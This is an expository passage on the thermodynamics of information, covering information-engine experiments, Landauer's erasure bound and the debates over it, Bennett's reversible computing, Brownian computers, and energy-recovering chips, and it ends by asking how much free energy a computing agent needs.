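Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues built what they call the first realisation of a Szilard-type demon (*Information heat engine*, 2010). They pinned a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface in water so that the pair could rotate but not drift away. Electric fields gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, and thermal motion sometimes carried it up a step but more often down. A camera recorded the pair's angle every 44 milliseconds. If the pair had moved into a chosen region on the uphill side, a computer shifted the staircase so that the pair would settle on the next step up; otherwise the computer left the staircase unchanged.

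The beads climbed when the shift came 1.1 milliseconds after the picture. They slid down when the delay was long, because the information was out of date by the time the computer used it. The beads were in the chosen region in only 5.9 per cent of cycles, so each picture provided just 0.22 nats of information. On average, the beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the shifts supplied as work, which is 28 per cent of the maximum set by the bound.

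Later engines came closer. *Lossless Brownian information engine* (2018) reports converting 98.5 per cent of the available information into work with a single particle in a laser trap. That percentage excludes information the engine cannot use, whereas Toyabe and colleagues calculated efficiency using all the information.

The closest match to Szilard's cycle uses an electron. In *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014) cooled two small metal islands to about 0.1 kelvin and let one extra electron tunnel between them. At the start, the electron was equally likely to be on either island. An electrometer detected which island it was on, and a rapid change of voltage trapped it there, as the wall does in Szilard's engine. The experimenters then slowly returned the voltage to its starting value, and the electron absorbed heat from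 its surroundings as it became able to move between the islands again.

The average work extracted over 2,944 cycles was 0.75 kT ln 2 per cycle. In cycles where the feedback was correct, the average was about 0.9 kT ln 2, short of the ideal because the process was not slow enough. In the remaining cycles, the demon trapped the electron on the wrong side, and each wasted far more energy than one bit can provide. Koski and colleagues estimate that the same voltage changes without any measurement would have consumed 1.55 kT ln 2 of work per cycle. At that temperature, one bit can provide only about 10⁻²⁴ joules of work.

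None of these three engines used its work to push another object, but the one in *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (Goerlich, Pollack and colleagues, 2025) did. It holds eight glass beads in a square box made of laser light, 16 micrometres on a side. One wall moves inwards only when the strip beside it is empty, so it compresses the beads without pushing them. Halving the box stores 7.26 kT. This is more than the 5.5 kT that eight molecules of an ideal gas would store, because beads take up room and resist crowding. To recover the energy, the experimenters removed one wall and let the escaping beads push a larger one. After subtracting the drift seen in control runs without the small beads, they measured 3.16 kT of mechanical work, a little under half of what was stored. They examined the compression as a series of separate equilibrium states, so the figures apply to an engine that runs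 very slowly.

They also found that the average yield per measurement is greatest when the strip has about a 37 per cent chance of being empty, regardless of how many beads there are. A wider strip stores more energy when it is empty but is empty less often. If the chance of finding it empty is p, the average yield is about −kT p ln p, which is greatest when p is 1/e.

*Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (Wei, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine in which measurement supplies energy as well as information. A quantum measurement can disturb what it measures, and here the disturbance raises the energy of a single trapped calcium ion. Measurement therefore replaces the hot bath. After one outcome, microwaves extract work from the ion; after the other, the ion settles towards a cold temperature. The efficiency was 59.1 per cent, against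 50 per cent for a standard engine cycle between the same two energy gaps. This figure cannot be compared with the earlier percentages, because the input includes the energy from the measurement and the energy needed to reset part of the memory. The experimenters calculated the reset energy but did not carry out the reset. Because reading the ion heats it, they collected the measurement statistics first, then cooled the ion, prepared it afresh in the state that each outcome would have left, and applied the matching step. The feedback was therefore not in real time.

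Demons that reset their own memory exist. In one described by De Oliveira Junior and colleagues, a microwave cavity acts as the memory for a superconducting circuit. The experimenters tracked the thermodynamics of both before clearing the cavity for the next cycle.

All these machines use far more free energy than they deliver. The laser that forms the box in Goerlich and colleagues' experiment has a power of 300 milliwatts, so in one second it emits about 10¹⁹ times the energy the beads returned in the whole expansion. *Photonic Maxwells demon as an energy resource* (2026) notes that single-particle demons do not appear to have practical applications. Experimenters have already extracted work from thermal light by measuring it at the level of a few photons, and the paper proposes another demon for light, modelled on earlier work with atoms. Toyabe and colleagues suggest a use that does not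 require a net gain, in which a large machine could supply the free energy needed to obtain information and then use that information to power a molecular device too small to drive directly.

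## Landauer's principle: the cost of erasing a bit

The minimum energy for resetting a demon's memory, kT ln 2 per random bit, also applies to computers, which constantly overwrite their memories. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed this minimum in 1961. It equals 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per random bit at 300 kelvin, which gives premise 1 a definite figure for computation.

### Deriving the bound

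Suppose that a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine sets it to 0. The cell had one bit of entropy and now has none, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. Under the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much. A bath at temperature T gains Q/T when it absorbs heat Q, and therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The cell has the same energy before and after, so this heat has to come from work that the machine does on it.

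D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, set out the general rule and its assumptions. They write the entropy of a memory as

S = k ln 2 · H + Σ p(x) S_x,

where H is the Shannon entropy of the stored data in bits, and S_x is the entropy that remains once somebody knows that the memory holds x, because its atoms and electrons are still moving about. If S_x is the same for all x, only H matters, and the least heat is kT ln 2 times the drop in H. The assumption is not a formality. If a cell's 0 state had twice as many microscopic arrangements as its 1 state, setting a random bit to 0 would lower the total entropy by half a bit, and setting it to 1 would lower it by one and a half.

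The minimum energy needed to erase a bit also depends on how uncertain its value is. If the bit is certain to be 0, it doesn't need resetting. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being 1, its entropy is 0.47 bits, so resetting it takes at least 0.47 kT ln 2 of energy.

D'Ambrosia and colleagues apply Landauer's principle to fitting a straight line to data and then erasing the data. The resulting slope is a single number, so nearly all the entropy of the data has to go into the surroundings, and the minimum energy required depends mainly on the number of data points. A million points, each a pair of 32-bit numbers, hold at most 64 million bits, so the minimum is at most 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

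### Heat that can come back

Popular accounts often describe kT ln 2 as energy that an eraser wastes. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, separate two parts of the heat:

heat released = Landauer cost + T × entropy production.

Erasing a memory takes at least kT ln 2 of work for each bit by which its entropy falls. This minimum work equals the rise in the memory's free energy, so a later step can recover it, just as lowering a weight can recover the work of lifting it. Any work beyond the minimum produces entropy and can't be recovered.

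A single particle in a cylinder can store one bit. A particle in the top half stands for a 1 and a particle in the bottom half for a 0, with equal probability. Moving a piston slowly down to the middle erases the bit, because the particle ends up in the bottom half wherever it started. This takes kT ln 2 of work, which passes to the surrounding heat bath as heat. If the piston then moves slowly back up, the particle returns all the work, as in Szilard's engine. The erasure is logically irreversible, since a 0 and a 1 both lead to a 0, but it is thermodynamically reversible. Recovering the work doesn't restore the original data, because the cylinder now holds a new random bit. If the piston had come down fast, no later movement could have returned all the work.

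A step can also be logically reversible but thermodynamically irreversible. Eve sends the same random bit to Alice and Bob, who are far apart, and Alice has to set hers to 0. For the pair of bits, this step is logically reversible because Alice's original value can be recovered from Bob's copy, and the pair has one bit of entropy both before and after. But Alice cannot consult Bob, so she has to use a method that works for either value, which releases kT ln 2 of heat. Since the entropy of the pair has not fallen, all of this heat comes from entropy production.

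Condon and colleagues call this a modularity cost. It arises whenever a gate clears a bit while another part of the chip holds a copy of the bit or a result computed from it. The minimum work that Landauer's principle requires can therefore be fully recovered only if the bit is unrelated to anything elsewhere, and few of a computer's working bits are.

### What a circuit loses

To analyse whole computations, Condon and colleagues describe a circuit as a set of wires that carry bits and gates that each act on a few wires. Every gate has a heat function Q(x), the average heat it releases on input x, in units of kT ln 2. The second law permits a heat function only if, for each output,

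Σ 2^(−Q(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers all inputs x that lead to that output. In an eraser, both inputs lead to 0. It can release one unit on either input, because ½ + ½ = 1. It can instead release 0.15 units on a 0 and 3.32 on a 1, which suits a wire that carries a 0 nine times in ten. The average on such a wire is 0.47 units, exactly the wire's entropy, so the gate produces no entropy.

On a random bit, this biased eraser would release 1.74 units on average, of which 0.74 is entropy production. Physicists call the excess a mismatch cost. If q is the distribution of inputs that suits a gate and p the distribution it actually receives, the mismatch cost is

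D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′),

where p′ and q′ are the corresponding distributions of outputs and D is the relative entropy, here in bits. For an eraser the last term is zero, because the output is always 0.

The circuit's layout matters as well. Take a circuit that outputs a 1 only if all n of its inputs are 1, an operation called AND. Condon and colleagues require it to finish with every other wire at 0, including the inputs, so that it is ready for reuse. Random inputs have n bits of entropy and the output is almost always 0, so the Landauer cost is almost exactly n bits whatever the layout. A tree combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. A chain brings in one input at a time. For 1,024 inputs, their formulas give these values, in bits:

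| Layout | AND steps in sequence | Landauer cost | Entropy production | Heat released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,530 |
| Chain | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2.2 | 1,026 |

The tree produces most of its 506 bits of entropy in the first layer. The AND of two random bits has 0.81 bits of entropy, all of it information about those two inputs. The gates that clear the inputs cannot use that information, so they release 2 units of heat where 1.19 would be enough, and there are 512 such pairs. In the chain, the running result is almost certain to be 0 after a few steps. It then contains almost no information about the bits being cleared, so clearing them separately wastes almost no heat. As n grows, the tree's entropy production grows in proportion, while the chain's stays below 2.3 bits. The chain's advantage is only in entropy production, since both layouts must release about n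 units of heat.

By Landauer's principle, the minimum heat released in sorting n distinct numbers from a random order grows as n log n. Batcher's sorting network, a standard arrangement of gates that each compare two numbers, releases heat that grows as n log² n, so for large n most of the heat is entropy production. Condon and colleagues also design a circuit that sorts with no entropy production. It makes a sorted copy, then erases the original one bit at a time, using the sorted copy and the original's remaining bits to select an eraser with the right bias for each bit.

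They get their low figures by assuming that engineers can build any gate the second law allows and run it infinitely slowly. They also show that finding the best heat functions for an arbitrary circuit is computationally intractable.

### Erasing quickly and accurately

A real eraser has to finish in a finite time. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of the same form as 𝓛²/τ for particles whose motion is dominated by friction. In this bound, the distance measures how far the probability has to move from the starting distribution to the final one.

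The bead that needed 2.3 kT to move one micrometre through water in one second can store a bit by sitting at either of two points one micrometre apart. Setting a random bit to 0 moves the bead in only half of all cases, so an ideal one-second erasure wastes about 1.2 kT on average. Adding Landauer's minimum of 0.69 kT brings the total to 1.9 kT. The total falls to 0.81 kT for a ten-second erasure and 0.70 kT for a hundred-second one.

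Greater accuracy adds little to the minimum work that Landauer's principle requires for erasure. That minimum is proportional to the drop in the bit's entropy. An eraser that should reset a random bit to 0 but leaves a 1 one time in ten lowers its entropy by 0.53 bits. One that fails once in a million lowers it by 0.99998 bits, so its minimum work is less than twice as large.

Rolandi and colleagues study a different kind of error, in a thermodynamic computer, which settles into a random distribution whose statistics encode an answer, such as the inverse of a matrix. The squared error is inversely proportional to the time spent sampling, and the minimum wasted work is inversely proportional to the time spent driving the device into the distribution. If the total time is fixed, a more accurate answer requires more sampling, which leaves less time for driving and wastes more work. The least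 wasteful driving schedule depends on the final distribution, which the user doesn't know in advance, so they construct schedules that waste almost as little work and don't require knowing it.

### Tests with beads and cold atoms

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the bound with a glass bead two micrometres across, which a laser could hold in either of two neighbouring traps. They lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards one side, and restored the barrier. The average heat released, which they calculated from the bead's recorded path, fell towards kT ln 2 as they lengthened the cycle.

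Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer made a more precise test in 2014. A computer tracked a bead and applied an electric force to imitate a chosen pair of traps. For very slow erasures, the average work agreed with kT ln 2 to within a few hundredths of kT. In a control experiment, they manipulated the bead in a similar way but left both states possible, and the work approached zero, which showed that the work in the erasures came from merging two states into one. Both groups counted only the energy exchanged with the bead, not the energy used by their lasers, cameras and amplifiers.

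Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, tested a broader relation. They prepared two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms, with atoms tunnelling between them, and then raised a barrier that separated the clouds within about two milliseconds. For up to 65 milliseconds afterwards they followed the differences between the clouds along their 49-micrometre length. They treated one stretch of that length as the system and the rest as its environment. For such a division,

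ΔS + ΔE/kT = ΔI + ΔD,

with entropies in nats. ΔS is the rise in the system's entropy, ΔE the energy that the environment gains, ΔI the rise in the mutual information between the two, and ΔD the change in how far the environment is from equilibrium. If the two parts start out uncorrelated and the environment starts at equilibrium, neither ΔI nor ΔD can be negative. Erasing a random bit makes ΔS equal to −ln 2, so ΔE must be at least kT ln 2, which is Landauer's bound.

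The measurements matched the theoretical predictions, and the two sides of the equation agreed. But Aimet and colleagues did not erase anything. The system's entropy rose, and very little energy moved into or out of the environment. The equation also follows algebraically for any isolated pair of quantum systems, so the agreement mainly confirms that the clouds were well isolated and that the method for reconstructing their state works.

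### Objections from Earman and Norton

Earman and Norton present their charge of circularity as a dilemma. If the derivation of Landauer's bound assumes the second law, it cannot explain why a demon has to obey that law. Without that assumption, the derivation needs another general principle linking information to entropy, and they hold that nobody has justified one.

The derivation from the second law is open to this objection, which weakens it as an argument against demons. The objection matters less for estimating how much energy computers need, since people who make such estimates already accept the second law. The equation that Aimet and colleagues tested also yields the bound without assuming the second law. This derivation assumes the microscopic equations of motion and a bath that begins at equilibrium, uncorrelated with the memory, though a critic can still ask what justifies assuming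 such a bath.

Norton also disputes the entropy that the derivation assigns to a memory. In an exchange of letters in the journal Inference (2019), he argues that a cell with random data has the same thermodynamic entropy as a blank one, because in either case the particle that stores the data sits in a single well. The physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan defend the bound with a procedure for a memory that has N wells:

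1. Lower the barriers between the wells, so that the particle can wander through all of them.
2. Push the particle slowly into the leftmost well with an electric field.
3. Raise the barriers again.
4. Slowly remove the field.

The particle ends up on the left whatever the memory held, and the procedure releases kT ln N of heat. Norton attributes the entropy to step 1, an irreversible expansion, and says nobody has proved that every eraser needs such a step. Jordan and Manikandan argue that an eraser without this step would have to treat the particle differently depending on where it started. The operator would then need a record of the data, so the data would have been moved rather than erased. Norton replies that this is speculation based on how present computers work.

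Condon and colleagues' accounting resolves part of this disagreement. If the data are random and unrelated to anything else, the particle is equally likely to be in any of the wells before and after the barriers come down, so step 1 produces no entropy and the heat can be recovered. If a record of the data exists elsewhere, the procedure releases the same heat, but step 1 produces k ln N of entropy and the heat cannot be recovered. This is not the general proof Norton demands, because Condon and colleagues assume that uncertainty about the data counts as thermodynamic entropy.

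In his reply in Inference, Norton puts more weight on thermal fluctuations. A molecular process that is almost in balance is nearly as likely to drift backwards as forwards. Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements. It implies that the finished state is r times as probable as the starting state only if its total entropy is higher by k ln r. Odds of 20 to 1 require an entropy increase of about 3k, more than four times Landauer's bound of k ln 2, and odds of 1,000 to 1 require about ten times the bound. Norton applies this to each step, including steps that erase nothing, and notes that cooling the device does not reduce the entropy required. In his view, a real eraser cannot reach Landauer's bound even in principle.

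Jordan and Manikandan reply that outside work moves the particle to the left, so the process does not have to wait for a favourable fluctuation. The bead experiments support this for the bead itself, but Norton's argument also covers the fields and circuits that push it, and the experimenters did not count the entropy those produced. That extra entropy might still be small per bit if one large controller drove billions of cells in unison. In any case, Norton's objection does not weaken premise 1, because it would mean that computation uses more free energy than Landauer's bound suggests.

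### The gap to present machines

The International Energy Agency, cited by Condon and colleagues, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects about 950 for 2030. The 2025 figure is 1.75 × 10¹⁸ joules, enough to erase about 6 × 10³⁸ random bits at the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin.

Estimates of the gap vary widely. Jordan and Manikandan write that silicon devices exceed the bound by a factor of about a thousand, a figure they take from a 2002 article, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that modern computers use a billion times more. The two figures probably measure different things. As a rough example, a transistor whose gate has a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads and charges to 0.7 volts stores ½CV², or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which is about 8,500 times kT ln 2. A multiplication involves many transistors and the wires between them, so it uses more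 energy. A processor that drew 700 watts and performed 10¹⁵ multiplications a second would use 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each, or about 240 million times the bound.

Rolandi and colleagues list several sources of the excess: precise timing, switching voltages, current that leaks through small transistors, and moving data to and from memory. Landauer's bound accounts for almost none of the electricity that computers now use. If the factor of a billion held for data centres as a whole, the bound for all their work in 2025 would be about 485 kilowatt-hours, roughly the energy in a tank of petrol.

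## Reversible computing and how little energy computation needs

Landauer's principle sets a minimum only for erasing data, so it would not apply to a computer that never erased anything. Ordinary computers erase data constantly. An AND gate takes in two bits and outputs one, and every new value of a variable overwrites the old one. Landauer argued in 1961 that useful computation could hardly avoid such steps. Charles Bennett, his colleague at IBM, showed in 1973 that it can avoid them, which leaves open how much free energy a computation needs.

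### Gates that run both ways

A gate is logically reversible if each output could have come from only one input. NOT is reversible, but AND is not, because its output is 0 for three different pairs of inputs. Condon and colleagues credit Tommaso Toffoli and Edward Fredkin with pioneering the study of reversible circuits. Three reversible gates are standard:

- The controlled NOT flips b if a is 1.
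- The Toffoli gate flips c if a and b are both 1.
- The Fredkin gate swaps b and c if a is 1.

| Input abc | Controlled NOT | Toffoli | Fredkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 | 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 111 | 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 100 | 111 | 101 |
| 111 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

Every column contains all eight patterns exactly once, so no two inputs give the same output. Applying any of the gates twice restores the original input. The Toffoli gate sets c to "a AND b" if c starts at 0, and to the opposite if c starts at 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from the second operation alone. The controlled NOT copies a into b if b starts at 0.

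The drawback is that unneeded intermediate results accumulate. To find the AND of four bits, a circuit of Toffoli gates combines the first two, combines the result with the third bit, and combines that with the fourth. Each result needs its own blank cell, but only the last is the answer. Erasing the other two would release heat, and keeping such results would eventually fill the memory.

### Compute, copy, uncompute

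Bennett's method clears the clutter without erasing it.

1. Compute the answer with reversible gates, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory with controlled NOTs.
3. Uncompute, which means applying the gates of step 1 again in the opposite order. Every working cell returns to 0.

Without the copy, step 3 would clear the answer too. The four-bit AND takes three Toffoli gates, one controlled NOT and three more Toffoli gates, and leaves only the four inputs and the answer. With 1,024 inputs it takes 2,047 gates, and Landauer's principle requires no heat from any of them. (The tree and chain circuits for the same task had to release about 1,024 units of heat because they also cleared their inputs.)

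Bennett worked with Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. His reversible version has an extra tape that records the history of the computation. This tape can get very long, since a program that runs for a billion steps in a kilobyte of memory may need room for a billion records. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) traces the first mention of reversible Turing machines to Yves Lecerf in 1963.

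### Applying a function 128 times

In 1989 Bennett published a method that needs much less memory. *Negentropy Overrated?*, an online discussion about computation in the distant future, gives the example of a computer that applies a function f 128 times in succession to a number x.

The basic routine starts with x and a blank register, and its compute, copy and uncompute steps leave x and f(x). Running it again with the same x clears the register, because the controlled NOTs that copied f(x) flip the same bits back.

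Applying f twice takes three calls. The computer writes y = f(x), then writes z = f(y), then calls the routine on x again to clear y. Only x and z remain. These three calls make up a new routine that applies f twice, and three uses of the new routine apply f four times:

- It writes f²(x) from x.
- It writes f⁴(x) from f²(x).
- It clears f²(x), using x.

Each doubling triples the number of calls. Since 128 is 2⁷, the whole job takes 3⁷ = 2,187 calls and leaves no garbage. Each doubling adds only one register, so the computer needs eight registers besides the one for x. According to the online discussion, the total is 11 times the memory needed to compute f once.

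*Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* gives the general rule that kⁿ applications of f take (2k − 1)ⁿ calls and n(k − 1) + 1 registers. With k = 128 and n = 1, the computer stores every value and then clears them all, which takes only 255 calls but 128 registers. As a compromise, k = 5 and n = 3 allow 125 applications in 729 calls with 13 registers.

Each call runs the program for f once forwards and once backwards, so 2,187 calls take 4,374 runs, about 34 times as many as an ordinary computer needs. The scheme therefore saves energy only if a reversible run dissipates less than about 1/34 as much as an ordinary one. For 2²⁰ (about a million) applications of f, a reversible run must dissipate less than about 1/6,650 as much.

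Erasing some data can take less energy than erasing none. The last third of the 2,187 calls only clears the halfway value, f⁶⁴(x). If that value has 1,000 bits, an ideal eraser could clear it with 1,000 kT ln 2 of work and avoid those 729 calls. This uses less energy whenever a call dissipates more than about 1.4 kT ln 2.

### Time against memory

For an ordinary program that takes T steps and uses S units of memory, the main reversible methods compare as follows, leaving out constant factors:

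| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett 1973 | T | S + T |
| Bennett 1989 | S × T^1.58 | S × log T |
| Lange, McKenzie and Tapp | up to exponential in T | S |

A program with S bits of memory can run for at most about 2^S steps before it repeats itself, so the logarithm of its running time is at most about S. Bennett's 1989 method therefore never needs more than about S² memory. The method of Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp keeps no history. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* explains that its reverse run goes through every starting configuration that could have led to the same end, which can take exponential time. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* describes a range of methods between these extremes that take less than exponential time and use less than quadratic memory.

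Nobody knows whether a reversible computer can run any program that ordinarily takes time T and memory S in time proportional to T and memory proportional to S. According to Condon and colleagues, the best known methods increase at least one of the two by more than a constant factor. They also cite a proof that constant overheads are impossible when the program can consult a hypothetical black box. Real programs have no such box, so the proof doesn't settle the question, but it rules out any general method that ignores what happens inside the program's steps. Bennett's 1989 method is optimal among those that only save and clear intermediate states.

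### Inputs, outputs and one-way functions

Storing the answer requires blank memory, and blanking used cells takes at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. This minimum depends on the length of the answer rather than the length of the computation. *Negentropy Overrated?* gives the extreme case of a one-terabyte document that a vast simulated civilisation takes an enormous time to write. If everything except the document is uncomputed, only one terabyte of memory has to be blanked.

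The input also remains in memory. A computer that processes a stream of new inputs has to clear the old ones, and Bennett's method can do so only if different inputs always give different answers. In that case, after finding f(x), the computer runs a program for the inverse function to work out x and uses the result to blank the register that holds x, leaving only f(x).

This fails in practice for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Multiplying two large primes is believed to be such a function. A computer can quickly multiply two 1,024-bit primes, but to clear them reversibly it would have to recover them from the product, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. A cleverer circuit can't avoid the problem, because if a fast reversible circuit turned x into f(x) and left nothing else behind, running it backwards would invert f just as fast,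 and f would not be one-way.

The computer can still erase the primes, which releases at most about 2,048 kT ln 2 of heat, or 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Almost all of this is entropy production, because the product still determines the primes. So the minimum heat released in computing a one-way function depends on both physics and how long the agent can wait.

### Errors

Stray heat and radiation flip bits. An error in the middle of a reversible computation also spoils the uncomputation, because working cells that should return to 0 no longer do. To correct errors, a machine has to record where they are, then clear that record before it can reuse the memory.

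Suppose a machine has 10¹² bits and each has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of flipping during a step. An error occurs about once every thousand steps, and specifying when and where it happened takes about 51 bits. Correcting these errors therefore dissipates an average of at least 0.05 kT ln 2 per step. That is tiny for a machine of this size, but the total grows in proportion to the number of steps.

A participant in *Negentropy Overrated?* objected that computation can't avoid using free energy, because correcting errors requires some. The reply was that the amount depends on the error rate, which better components could reduce almost to zero. Known physics sets no obvious lower limit on that rate, although protecting the stored bits may also take free energy.

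### Wandering forwards

A reversible computation has no preferred direction, so something has to move it forward. Thermal motion alone can do this in a Brownian computer, where random jostling carries the machine from one state to the next. Because each state has one predecessor and one successor, the states form a line, and the machine is as likely to move back as forward. After n random jumps it has typically moved about √n places, so t steps of progress take about t² jumps, or about 10¹⁸ for a billion-step program. Even after that many jumps, the chance of finding the machine in its final state at any given moment is only about 1/t.

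Bennett proposed a slight forward push. Utsumi, Golubev and Peper (2023), in *Thermodynamic cost of Brownian computers in the stochastic thermodynamics of resetting*, give its cost as kT ln r per step, where r is the ratio of the forward rate to the backward one. If r is 1.1, each step of progress releases 0.095 kT, about a seventh of kT ln 2, and takes 21 jumps on average. For small pushes, the cost of t steps made in n jumps is about

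2t²/n × kT.

This has the same form as the bound 𝓛²/τ for slow processes. If n is about t², the total is only a few kT however long the program is, so the push doesn't require a fixed amount of energy per step.

Fredkin and Toffoli proposed using momentum instead. In their ballistic computer, colliding balls carry the bits, so computing time is proportional to the number of steps, even without a driving force. However, a small error in one ball's path grows with every collision, and correcting it uses free energy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard later models as more physically realistic.

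### Does the machine need resetting?

John Norton, who also disputes Landauer's principle, argued in 2013 that a Brownian computer is thermodynamically irreversible. The machine starts in one known state but could later be in any of N states, like a gas that has spread through a box. Its entropy has risen by k ln N, so returning it to the start takes at least kT ln N of work.

An energy trap at the final state makes the answer easy to find but increases the energy needed. With a billion states and odds of 99 to 1 that the machine is in the trap, the formula that Utsumi and colleagues quote gives 25 kT, compared with 21 kT without a trap. The energy needed grows without limit as the odds approach certainty. They avoid this by stopping the machine when it first reaches the final state. In their simulations, the average energy needed for the reset was still close to kT ln N, where N is the number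 of states.

*Harvesting Brownian Motion* (Doty, Kornerup and colleagues, 2023) describes machines that never need a reset. They draw random samples, such as large random primes, so they take no input from outside. The design roughly doubles the number of states so that a large share of them, rather than only one, contain a finished sample. It works best when the machine has spread evenly over its states, a condition that Norton treats as a loss.

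In one version, an observer looks at a marker that can be −1, 0 or 1 and accepts a sample only if the marker has changed sign since the previous sample. This takes four tries per sample on average and produces exactly the intended distribution. In another version, every try succeeds, but the distribution is approximate. The wait between samples grows as the square of the computation's length.

The observer still has to record the samples and clear the marker readings, which takes a fixed amount of energy per sample. A stronger objection is that a machine must dissipate a constant amount of energy per step if nobody knows beforehand how long it will run. Doty and colleagues reply that most sampling programs have a known upper limit on their running time.

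Their result refutes the claim that every Brownian computation must spend free energy on a reset. It doesn't cover a machine that receives a new input each time, because changing the input disturbs the machine. Even where the energy requirement Norton describes applies, it is small, because doubling the number of states adds only kT ln 2.

### Chips that recover energy

Practical designs use voltages to drive the computation and try to get the energy back. When an ordinary chip connects an empty capacitor, a component that stores charge, to a supply at voltage V, it loses ½CV² as heat in the wires. It loses the same again when it discharges the capacitor. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually, so that the capacitor's voltage stays close to the supply's. If the wires have resistance R and the rise takes a time τ much longer than RC, the loss is about

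(RC/τ) × CV².

For a transistor gate with a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads at 0.7 volts and a resistance of 10,000 ohms, the time constant RC is one picosecond. Raising the voltage over 100 picoseconds loses 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, a fiftieth of the loss from sudden charging. Leakage limits how much energy slower charging can save, since a slower circuit leaks for longer.

*RENESIS* (2026) presents software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible adiabatic ones. It explains that the logic must be reversible too, because the circuit can recover charge only along a conducting path, and that path exists only if the circuit uncomputes the state. Otherwise the charge's energy is lost as heat. For each design, the software compares the energy recovered with the extra wires and gates required. *RENESIS* describes adiabatic circuits as best suited to highly repetitive calculations that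 keep the hardware busy.

The London company Vaire has tested such a chip, with deliberately simple logic consisting of shift registers and adders. Before the chip was delivered, Vaire said simulations showed energy savings of 50 per cent (Clarke, *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). In May 2025 it said initial tests of the chip's components pointed to a halving of electricity use, but nobody had independently verified the claim (Kahn 2025). Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in a test in August 2025, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. It quotes Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, as saying that no earlier chip combined reversible logic with an on-board energy-recovering power supply.

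Outside engineers told Science News that Vaire was closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but that adiabatic computing is slow and will take a long time to become mainstream. Vaire itself forecasts a 4,000-fold improvement over 10 to 15 years, according to Boing Boing (2025), whereas a 30 per cent saving is a 1.4-fold improvement.

### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, which removes one of the main sources of loss. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) reports circuits that dissipate less than kT ln 2. This is compatible with Landauer's principle because a shift register moves bits without erasing them.

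Other results come from models rather than working hardware. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models a circuit that recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. The logic and the resistors that damp unwanted oscillations dissipate the rest. *Asynchronous Reversible Computing Unveiled Using Ballistic Shift Registers* (2022) simulates something closer to Fredkin and Toffoli's ballistic computer. A moving pulse of magnetic flux carries each bit. When the pulse reaches a storage cell, it uses the energy of its motion to swap its bit with the stored one.

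These circuits need refrigeration. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit at −269 °C that switches for an estimated five times the Landauer limit. The bit is not reversible logic, but it has the same refrigeration problem. Landauer's limit is 72 times lower at that temperature than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator multiplies the total energy needed by 72 when it moves the heat into a room at 300 kelvin, which exactly cancels the saving. A million-fold advantage over today's chips would shrink to about 14,000-fold, and real refrigerators would reduce it further.

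### What is left of premise 1

A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi needs 3.3 × 10¹⁵ bits of blank memory to store 10¹⁵ digits. If that memory starts out full of random data, blanking it takes at least 9.5 microjoules at 300 kelvin. The machine also needs energy to correct errors and to drive the computation forward, and it can reduce the energy for driving by running more slowly. Landauer's principle does not require it to spend energy on each intermediate result.

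Premise 1 therefore holds for computation too, but the free energy required need not be proportional to the number of steps, apart from a small share needed to handle errors. *Negentropy Overrated?* opens by concluding that negentropy would matter little to a distant future civilisation that valued computation. One participant objected that, with time and memory fixed, more negentropy would still allow more computation. The author agreed, but argued that even an unlimited supply would be worth only a modest increase in time and memory.

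The objection is strongest for an agent with a deadline. In the formula for the forward push, a thousandfold increase in speed takes a thousand times the energy, so such an agent has a reason to want more free energy even if its hardware is ideal. An agent that can wait has much less reason to want more, and may run short of memory before it runs short of free energy. The argument hardly applies to present machines, because the best measured energy saving from a reversible chip is about a third and nearly all computation still erases information as it runs.

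## The cost of keeping a physical state unchanged

An agent may want a statue to keep its shape, a record to stay readable, or an animal to stay alive. The relation W − ΔF = T ΔS_tot does not require a continuous supply of free energy for such goals, because a state that does not change has a ΔF of zero and need not produce any entropy. If a goal did take free energy every second, the total needed over time would have no upper limit. A diamond in a drawer draws no power, but an animal gives off heat for as long as it lives.

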